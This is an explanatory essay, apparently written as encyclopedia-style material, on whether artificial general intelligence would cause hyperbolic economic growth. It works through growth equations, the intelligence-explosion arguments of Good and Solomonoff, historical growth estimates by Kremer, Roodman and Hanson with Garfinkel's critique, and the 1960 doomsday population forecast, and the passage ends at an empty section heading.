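# Would artificial general intelligence cause hyperbolic growth?

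## What does it mean to say that growth after AGI would be hyperbolic?

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, steeply enough that the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Some AI researchers and economists expect roughly this kind of growth to follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Their argument is that AI can help improve AI. Until recently, only people did the research that improves technology, and a company cannot manufacture more researchers. But it can run more copies of an AI system on more chips and have them develop a better system. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, progress speeds up.

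Other researchers doubt that this would happen, or that it would last. Ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are gone, some tasks may be hard to automate, and it takes time to make chips, build power stations and run experiments. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to people using words like "exponential" and "explosion" to mean different things. A single equation can clear up most of the confusion over words.

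### Four kinds of growth from one equation

Let y be the growing quantity, which could be world output or the efficiency of AI software, and let t be time in years. Then write

dy/dt = k·y^(1+ε)

The left side is the amount that y gains per year. On the right, k is a constant that sets the initial percentage growth rate, and ε (epsilon) measures how that rate responds to the size of y. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, k·y^ε.

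If ε is −1, y drops out of the right side and grows linearly, gaining the same amount every year. If ε is 0, y grows exponentially, gaining the same percentage every year, and the solution is y = y₀·e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting value. If ε is between −1 and 0, y grows faster than linearly, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the curve is quadratic when ε is −½.

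Above 0 the percentage rate rises as y grows, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. Growth of that sort is superexponential. The solution is now

y(t) = y₀ / (1 − ε·g₀·t)^(1/ε)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. The denominator shrinks to zero at the date t* = 1/(ε·g₀), and y goes to infinity there. Mathematicians call this date a finite-time singularity, and they call the growth that leads up to it hyperbolic, because at ε = 1 the graph is an ordinary hyperbola. (Under other equations growth can outrun every exponential and still never reach infinity at a finite date, so "superexponential" is the wider term.)

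Suppose an economy starts out growing at 3% a year and ε is 0.5. Its growth rate then rises with the square root of its size, so when output has quadrupled, the growth rate has doubled to 6%. The first doubling of output takes about 19.5 years, the second 13.8 and the third 9.8, each lasting about 71% as long as the one before. After 60 years the economy is 100 times its original size and is growing at 30% a year. The singularity comes at about year 67.

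| Year | Linear (ε = −1) | Exponential (ε = 0) | Hyperbolic (ε = 0.5) | Growth rate on the hyperbolic path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.3% |
| 40 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 7.5% |
| 60 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 100 | 30% |
| 66 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 | 300% |

For the first two decades, the exponential and hyperbolic paths are so close that someone with noisy data could easily mistake one for the other. Later, the gap between them widens very quickly.

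On any hyperbolic path, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after nine-tenths of the time to the singularity, but how long that takes and how much the economy must grow first depend heavily on ε. With ε = 1, the same economy reaches 30% growth after 30 years, by which time it is ten times larger. With ε = 0.1, it needs 300 years and must become ten billion times larger, which some physical limit would very probably prevent. An economy can therefore be hyperbolic in the mathematical sense without its growth ever becoming dramatic.

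The common phrase "exponential self-improvement" misdescribes the claim about AGI, which is that the growth rate itself would rise. In steady exponential growth, the rate stays constant and ε in the equation is 0. Rich economies already grow this way. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2021) reports that income per person in the United States has grown at around 2% a year for 150 years. Exponential growth can also be much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Training efficiency therefore multiplied by about two and a half each year, but if that yearly factor stays the same, ε is still 0.

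### Good's explosion and Solomonoff's four years

The claim goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century.

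Good described a loop but did not say how fast it would run. Even if each machine is better than the last, progress may level off. If the first redesign gains 10 points on some scale, and each later one gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20. Cunningham and colleagues object to Good's "unquestionably" for this reason. Full automation of AI research does not guarantee an explosion if returns diminish, or if the loop has to wait for something that AI cannot supply.

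Twenty years later, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff added growth rates to the idea. In Ord's simplified version, computing speed doubles every two years until AI systems take over the research that keeps it doubling. The first doubling after that still takes two years, but the AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes only one year. The doubling after that takes half a year, then a quarter. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This is the hyperbolic equation with ε = 1. Speed after t years is 4/(4 − t) times the original, so it is twice as fast at year 2, four times at year 3 and eight times at year 3½.

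The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes much the same series from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky and calls the process a speed explosion. He distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion because machines could in principle get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. If both happened together, each generation of machines would be more intelligent than the last and would design its successor more quickly.

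The original model was a little different from the retelling. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, was concerned with how many researchers there are, and the series of halving intervals does not appear there. The model has two parts:

- The computing power that a dollar buys improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together. With the human community alone, it doubles every four years.
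- A fixed yearly budget goes on artificial researchers, and it buys more of them as computing gets cheaper.

When the artificial researchers match the human ones in number, the doubling time drops from four years to two, and then keeps falling. Together, the two parts give an equation in which the community's growth depends on the square of its size, and the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any budget above zero. With a budget that could buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price, Solomonoff put the wait for this singularity at 4.6 years. A tenth of that budget gave 11.1 years, and a hundredth gave 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because the growth comes mostly from the falling price of computing.

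### Nobody expects infinity

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity either. He noted that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid as they approach it. The weakest part of the model was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, because past price declines had depended on a series of quite new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. "Though infinity is a bit high", Solomonoff wrote, a hundredfold growth of the scientific community in about 11 years seemed very likely on a medium-sized budget.

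Ord is unsure whether anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. These researchers claim that a hyperbola would fit the path of AI progress or of output over some important stretch, and fit it better than an exponential would. Exponential models are routinely used in the same way. Some bacteria double every twenty minutes, and Jones notes that at that rate a colony would weigh as much as the Earth within two days. Biologists still use an exponential for the early part of the curve and expect the food to run out.

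Hyperbolic growth has to stop before it reaches its singularity, but it can continue for most of the time leading up to it and make the economy many times larger. If some limit stopped the economy in the worked example at 100 times its starting size, the equation would have held for 60 of the 67 years before the singularity. Similarly, Chalmers argues that the laws of nature rule out infinite speed and infinite intelligence, but that human brains are probably nowhere near the limits those laws set, so machines might far surpass brains before slowing down.

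The reply is fair, but once the proponents accept a ceiling, the size of the explosion depends on where the ceiling is, which the growth equation doesn't specify. They have to argue separately that the ceiling is high and that nothing else stops the explosion before it gets there.

### An explosion in AI and an explosion in output

Good and Solomonoff were writing about the abilities and numbers of machines. Their claims and the claim that the world economy would explode could each be true without the other.

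*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, uses "intelligence explosion" for a sharp acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They call the weaker case "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to make AI progress speed up without any growth in human labour or in computing power supplied from outside. Their strict definition of an intelligence explosion is tidy but describes something nobody expects, whereas Chan and Winter's looser definition describes an event that could happen and that people could recognise as it happened.

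The usual economic measure is gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as GWP growth of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 3% a year world output doubles in a little over 23 years, and at 30% it doubles in about two years and eight months. The 30% figure comes from the work of Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, who was trying to forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive and had defined it as AI that drives GWP to grow by 20 to 30% a year.

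Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a stricter definition, which requires GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a war halved world output and rebuilding fully restored it the following year, output would grow by 100% that year but only return to its earlier peak, so the growth would not count as explosive.

The 30% threshold for explosive growth is about how fast the economy grows, not the shape of the curve. If an economy grew at exactly 35% every year, its growth would be explosive but only exponential. Growth in the worked example is hyperbolic from the first day but takes 60 years to become explosive. Authors do not always make this distinction. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calls any superexponential growth "explosive", so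 its results cannot be compared directly with forecasts of 30% growth.

There are good reasons to think that AI could improve rapidly without output growing rapidly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI that was superhuman in every domain might not speed up technological progress very much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulation all take time. AGI as defined above covers only cognitive work, so physical work would need robots as well. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems might improve quickly at the narrow job of optimising AI research without improving much at the broader range of tasks that customers pay for.

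The economy could also take off while AI research continued at an ordinary pace. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of full automation, conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, since machines could then build more machines. In their view, automating research would hasten the change but might not cause it by itself.

### The ideas equation

Nobody can observe ε directly. Its value depends on how research turns effort into progress, and most models of growth after AGI take their account of that from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Jones was correcting an earlier family of growth models with a prediction that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts: that a larger research effort would bring faster growth. In the notation of Jones's later work, with a constant for research productivity written out, the corrected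 equation is

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

- A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology. For a whole economy it measures how much a given set of workers and machines can produce. For AI it can stand for the efficiency of the software, meaning how much useful work a given amount of computing yields.
- dA/dt is the yearly addition to that stock.
- R is research effort, in the simplest case the number of researchers.
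- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each unit of research effort is.
- λ (lambda) measures how far extra researchers duplicate one another. At λ = 1 twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas a year. At λ = 0.5 they produce only 41% more, because they chase the same results and get in each other's way.
- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At β = 0 a constant research force keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate. At β = 1 every doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

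The equation's implications depend on how R, the number of researchers, changes. If R is fixed, the equation has the same form as the one at the start of the section, with ε equal to −β. Since β is above zero, the percentage growth rate falls over time. If R grows by n% a year, technology settles into steady exponential growth of λ·n/β percent a year, the rate at which the extra effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty. With λ = 1, β = 2 and 4% more researchers every year, technology grows at 2% a year. A constant growth rate therefore requires ever more researchers, which in the end only a growing population can provide.

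AI changes the source of R. When AI systems do all the research, the effective number of researchers is the amount of computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, which is A itself. Putting R = C·A into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With the stock of chips held fixed, ε is now λ − β. Software progress is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, exponential if the two are equal, and fades if λ is smaller, even though machines are doing all the work. Chan and colleagues express the same test using r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, so the dividing line is r = 1. Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at an equation of the same type for output. Its exponent is the economy's returns to scale, and growth is hyperbolic when that exponent exceeds 1.

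Ord points out that A in this derivation represents efficiency. The equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but no increase in each worker's intelligence, so it may understate what would happen if AI systems also worked on making themselves more intelligent. It could also overstate growth because it treats λ and β as fixed. Cunningham and colleagues deliberately avoid that assumption because research may run short of human judgement, data or computing power as it speeds up. AI progress could then drive its own acceleration for a while before dropping back below the threshold.

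## Did population and output grow hyperbolically in the past?

In the ideas equation, progress speeds itself up only if better technology brings more researchers. AI may do that in future, and better farming did it more slowly in the past by supporting more people, who had more ideas. If that loop ran for thousands of years, population and output should have grown hyperbolically, and hyperbolic growth after AGI would be a return to that earlier pattern.

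Growth certainly sped up at some point. In 1960 there were about 3 billion people, and the population was growing by 2% a year. If it had always grown at that rate, only two people would have been alive around the year 900. The dispute is over how the growth rate rose from almost nothing to 2%, particularly whether it climbed smoothly or in a few jumps.

### More people, more ideas, more food

The classic case for a smooth climb comes from an economist, Michael Kremer. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, collected estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990 and compared the population at each date with its growth rate up to the next. Across 37 such periods, growth was faster by about 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero. Growth was therefore roughly proportional to population,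 which is the hyperbolic equation with ε = 1. (Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a similar curve in 1960, without an economic theory behind it.)

The table gives some of Kremer's figures. The last column is the growth rate that exact proportionality would imply.

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth until the next estimate (% a year) | Growth if proportional (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
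| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

The two growth columns are close in the rows from 1000 to 1960, but not in the ancient rows. Around 5000 BCE, population was growing about 13 times as fast as the line implies. By 1 CE, growth had fallen to less than half its rate of a thousand years earlier, although the population had more than tripled. These errors barely affect the regression because it measures them in percentage points, and an error of 0.1 points in antiquity is small compared with one of 0.4 points in 1960.

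When Kremer dropped everything before 200 BCE, the slope barely changed, and three other sets of population estimates also showed growth rising with population. When he estimated the exponent from the data, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4, depending on the sample and the weighting. He also argued that random errors in the figures would weaken the pattern he found. A historian who underestimates the population at some date will overestimate growth up to the next date, which makes a low population appear to go with high growth.

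His explanation joins two older ideas. Thomas Malthus held that population grows until food per person is back at subsistence. The economist Simon Kuznets held that a larger population contains more inventors, and everyone can use an invention without using it up. Kremer wrote output as

Y = A·P^α

where A is technology, P is population, and α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less food than the last. The remainder, 1 − α, is land's share of output. When technology improves, people have more surviving children until income per person returns to subsistence, which makes P proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If land's share is one-third, a doubling of technology ends up supporting eight times as many people. Kremer then assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so that technology's growth rate is proportional to P. Population's growth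 rate must then be proportional to P as well.

The loop can survive ideas getting harder to find. With the λ and β of the ideas equation, Kremer's more general model gives

ε = λ − β·(1 − α)

If λ and β are both 1 and land's share is one-third, then ε is ⅔ and growth is still hyperbolic. Each new idea makes the next one harder to find, but it also lets the economy feed enough additional inventors to more than make up for that.

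### Regions cut off by the sea

The theory also predicts that if regions start with similar technology and population densities and cannot learn from one another, technology will advance faster in the larger ones because they have more inventors. Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated five such regions by flooding the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If they met the starting conditions, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology.

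By 1500, among five regions that had been isolated from one another, the larger ones had more advanced technology. The Old World was the largest and most advanced, with about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, and 0.36 people per square kilometre. Australia had hunter-gatherers and a density of about 0.03. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if size had no effect on progress, the odds of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

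The comparison is valuable because it does not rely on guesses about the population in 5000 BCE. But those odds overstate the support for the theory, since the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals. The ranking is also evidence only that more people produce more ideas (λ > 0). Larger regions would have got ahead even if ideas were becoming harder to find fast enough to slow growth everywhere.

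### Roodman's random histories

David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, studied output instead of population because he considered it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a series of 36 estimates of GWP. It begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. In simplified form, his model is

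growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is GWP, s sets the overall pace, and δ allows for steady decay, such as machines wearing out. B is the exponent called ε in the equation for hyperbolic growth.

The main innovation in Roodman's model is its random shocks. A plague or the fall of an empire leaves a smaller economy, which then innovates more slowly, so an early misfortune can delay all later growth. Kremer's regression gave each period a separate error and left out these lasting effects. Roodman used stochastic calculus, which financial economists use to model share prices, so that random shocks could alter the path at every instant. The method also handles unevenly spaced data, and his first two estimates are 5,000 years apart while his last two are nine years apart. He also hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible in the model rather than certain.

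To estimate the model, he calculated the probability distribution that a given set of parameters implies for each observation, given the one before it. He then searched for the parameters that make the observed sequence most likely, giving the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, every doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

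Next he ran the fitted model 10,000 times from the 10,000 BCE starting point. Actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulated histories. This is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem, because he had chosen the parameters using the whole series and the simulated histories spread out enormously. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language account of the work, plots a sample of 20. One economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and others still have not by 5000 CE.

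A harder test is to fit the model only to data from before a given date, then check where the next observation falls in the predicted distribution. If the model were right, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles, with no runs of high or low values. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier acceleration, and the four observations since 1990 were all low. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model predicts.

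Even with randomness included in the model, simulated world output almost certainly becomes infinite. Starting from 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the probability that it never happens is about 1 in 10^69. These figures depend on the equation being right, and there was already reason to doubt it. A smooth hyperbola with an exponent of 0.55 and a singularity in 2047 would have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output had actually grown at about 3.7% a year, doubling in 19 years.

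The date also varies with the choice of data. Other versions of the GWP series gave medians of 2041 and 2060, and population alone gave 2175. When Roodman fitted the model to output per person, the median simulated history exploded by 6600 BCE, so the model fails for that quantity.

### Hanson's three eras

The economist Robin Hanson interpreted much the same record as a few long periods of steady growth. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) takes a GWP series from DeLong (1998), replaces its oldest population figures with newer estimates, and extends it back to two million BCE. In Hanson's model, each way of life grows exponentially at its own fixed rate. A faster-growing one starts out too small to notice and eventually overtakes the one before it. Each transition has an extra parameter that sets how sudden it is.

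| Era | Doubling time | Date it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

In the fitted model, the changeover to farming was sharp, but the one to industry was so gradual that it was only about half complete in 2000. This is how Hanson reconciled a 6.3-year doubling time with an economy that was then doubling about every 15 years.

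His curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. His curve would be expected to fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has at most three. It also implies that the world economy is moving towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, so growth should be speeding up towards 11% a year, but this has not happened in recent decades.

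Hanson then asked what a fourth era would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by the two speed-ups in the table gives a doubling time of 2.3 or 1.3 weeks. He thought such an era could well begin within the next century. He calculated that at a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow by a larger factor in six years than it had in the previous two million.

This is a lot to infer from two transitions. Hanson also used an earlier speed-up, from the growth of animal brains to that of human hunters, which gave a next doubling time of 2.1 weeks. A variant of his model that adds four exponentials gave a range from about 18 days to four years. Hanson also refitted his preferred version using only the data up to 1900. That fit predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it actually grew 37-fold. It also dated the changeover to industry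 to about 2060, 40 years later than the fit to the full data.

### Where the ancient numbers come from

Kremer, Roodman and Hanson disagree about the shape of the curve, but for the period from 10,000 BCE to 1900 they all depend on the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978). From 200 BCE onwards, McEvedy and Jones added up regional estimates based mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates they relied on archaeology and anthropology. They jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

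Other historians' totals rarely differ from theirs by more than 30%, but Roodman found that authors have largely copied and adjusted one another's figures, so this agreement is weaker support than it seems. He took his uncertainty estimates from a database built for climate research, which puts the error in world population at ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

Output is harder to estimate than population because it also requires a figure for income per person. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world income per person for 1 CE, 1000 and 1500, and at shorter intervals after that. Roodman assumed $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and filled the remaining gaps by supposing that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows average income falling between 1300 and 1400, around the time of the Black Death, although historians think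 that survivors in Europe became richer. DeLong instead measured how income and population growth moved together from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, and projected that relationship back a million years.

In Maddison's figures, income per person was $467 in 1 CE, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. A GWP series before 1500 is therefore little more than the population series multiplied by a nearly constant number, so it adds almost no independent evidence. What We Owe the Future's literature review *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two estimates of long-run world growth that come close to best practice, Maddison's and DeLong's. Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500, and DeLong took his population figures from Kremer.

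### Garfinkel's critique

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, argued that figures like these cannot support the claim that growth was hyperbolic. He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He accepted that growth rose sharply around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that the rise continued an older trend. He thought a one-off transition fit the evidence at least as well.

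A calculation with Kremer's table supports him. Population grew by an average of 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500, which looks like acceleration. But if the true population in 1 CE was 50% higher, at 255 million instead of 170 million, which is well within the 75% margin, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed.

Garfinkel also fitted a growth equation with a free exponent to the population data up to 1700. The exponent came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, which corresponds to exponential growth. Giving longer periods more weight pushed the exponent above zero, but mostly because of one interval, from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, in which population supposedly rose from 4 million to 5 million.

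Radiocarbon dating provides a source of evidence other than McEvedy and Jones. Archaeologists can use the number of dated remains from each period as a rough gauge of how many people were alive. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly applied this method to the Holocene, the roughly 12,000 years since the last ice age. They found that for most of that time population grew by about 0.04% a year, and that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foragers living at the same time. The steady rate counts against Kremer's account, and the equal rates for farmers and foragers count equally against Hanson's, in which farming was the great break. But Garfinkel was unsure how far to trust radiocarbon counts, and they may mislead most when people change how they live and what they leave behind.

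Garfinkel also objected that Kremer's model attributes faster growth mainly to a larger number of inventors and leaves out institutions, culture and sources of energy, which most economic historians put near the centre of their explanations. He reported that the model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from recent data. The formula for ε above shows how that could happen. Roodman cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that β is about 3.1 in the modern United States. With that β, λ at 1 and land's share at one-third, ε is very slightly negative. If land's share is instead one-tenth, which Kremer considered reasonable once capital is counted, ε is about 0.7. The prediction therefore depends on β and land's share, which nobody has measured for the ancient world.

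### The replies

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, agreed that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to use, but thought that discarding them removes only one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration. He argued that three separate exponentials need more parameters than one noisy hyperbola, so they should have to fit much better to be as believable. He also thought the exponentials fit badly after 1500, when the data improve and growth keeps rising. Garfinkel answered that nobody should expect a tidy curve in the middle of a transition. He added that the population figures for those centuries are still partly guesswork, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World an unusual boost.

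Roodman's main objection was that Garfinkel had often tested whether the exponent equals 1, although any value above 0 produces a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman granted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that all the episodes may be over. But he denied that a history of episodes is a reason to expect stable growth, since Hanson had modeled growth as a series of episodes and projected doubling times of weeks.

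Garfinkel largely agreed with that too. If the growth rate has jumped twice, he wrote, the odds of at least one more jump are probably better than even. He didn't say when, and the odds for a given century depend on whether one counts in years or in doublings of output. Two jumps in 12,000 years suggest a chance of less than 2% per century. But output has doubled only about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, and two jumps in 15 doublings suggest roughly even odds for a century in which output doubles every 19 years. Christiano preferred to count in doublings, arguing that a faster-growing economy also changes faster. There have been too few jumps to show whether he is right.

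### How much a fitted curve can settle

The long-run data rule out a constant growth rate for the whole of history, and no plausible correction to the ancient figures would change that. Rich countries' steady growth since the nineteenth century is therefore a poor guide to what is possible over longer periods. The data cannot show whether growth followed a noisy hyperbola or sped up in a few jumps, because the two patterns differ mainly between 10,000 BCE and 1500. Kremer's table has only 19 estimates for those years, many of them uncertain by half or more.

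A good fit also doesn't make the projected date reliable. Roodman tested his result by multiplying the oldest GWP figures by 2.7, and then by dividing them by 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones. The median explosion date moved only to 2043 and 2050. The date therefore depends little on the ancient record and mostly on the modern observations, which his model fits worst. Garfinkel cautioned more generally that when the growth of almost anything has recently sped up, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits. He suspected that growth then settles at a new rate more often than it keeps accelerating.

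Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker, but would survive, if past growth turned out not to be hyperbolic. His reason was that economic models predict an explosion from the automation of research and production regardless of what happened in antiquity. That seems right, and it means the case depends mostly on those models. Kremer's feedback loop required extra output to lead to more people, and therefore more inventors. Historical population figures cannot establish whether machines would create the same feedback.

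## Why did the acceleration stop, and how did forecasts based on it turn out?

The best-known forecast from a hyperbola is in *Doomsday*, where von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that world population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. By that day, population had passed 8 billion and many countries were worrying about low birth rates instead, as Gibbs (2026) reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

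### The doomsday equation

The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, population roughly doubles whenever the time left until 2026.87 halves. The exponent corresponds to an ε of about 1.01 in the general growth equation. The curve typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7%.

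Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that humans are different because they can communicate. A larger human population can cooperate more effectively against hunger and other hazards, so its growth rate should rise with its size. They also argued that the forecast was a modest extrapolation because the singularity lay only 4% beyond their last observation, counting in years from the time of Christ, though population had to grow from 3 billion to infinity in that interval.

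The exact day was partly a joke. The point 0.87 of the way through 2026 falls on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, and the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) and says its purpose was to get people to act on population growth. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just over two children.

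The table compares the formula with what happened.

| Year | Population from the formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Growth rate from the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% | 1% |

For three decades the formula underestimated population. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But by 1980 the actual growth rate was already below the formula's and falling, while the formula's was rising. The predicted population took more than another decade to overtake the actual population, because the actual population had grown faster than predicted in the 1960s.

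After that the gap widened quickly. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), the formula had population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Even if the singularity is moved to 2032, the latest date within the margin of error, and the other constants are left alone, the formula gives about 15 billion people in 2020, almost twice the true number.

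Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, re-examined the claim of hyperbolic population growth using figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Population grew exponentially at first, by about 0.03% a year, and entered a hyperbolic phase only around 1700. Extrapolating that phase gives a singularity in 2030, which is no more believable than the earlier forecast of 2026.

### Richer families had fewer children

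Kremer's feedback loop depended on extra output leading to more people. Davidson dates the end of that link in the developed countries to about 1880, when people there began having fewer children even though incomes were rising, a change called the demographic transition. Better technology still raised output, but the extra output now made people richer and better educated rather than more numerous.

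Economists call an input accumulable if it grows when output grows. Machines are accumulable, since a richer economy can build more of them. Before the transition, labour was accumulable too, and technology grew along with it because more people had more ideas. Davidson argues that with all three inputs growing together, the feedback loop was strong enough to keep raising the growth rate. Once labour was no longer accumulable, capital and technology were not enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

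A hyperbola continued to fit world population for another century after the link broke around 1880, because the demographic transition came later in poorer countries. Better medicine, sanitation and food production cut their death rates while birth rates stayed high, so world population growth kept rising until the 1960s. It then fell as the transition spread. The loop had stopped working in the countries with the most advanced technology 80 years before the doomsday paper appeared, but this was not visible in the world total.

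A rival explanation is that growth stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson thinks this is probably wrong. In several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating despite the rising difficulty if population had still responded to output, and the demographic transition would have ended the acceleration even if ideas had remained much easier to find. Kremer's formula for ε only partly supports this, because with Bloom's high estimate of β, its prediction depends on land's share of output. The demographic transition is the better explanation, mainly because the fall in fertility is well documented, but it may not be the full explanation.

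### Why growth settled near 2%

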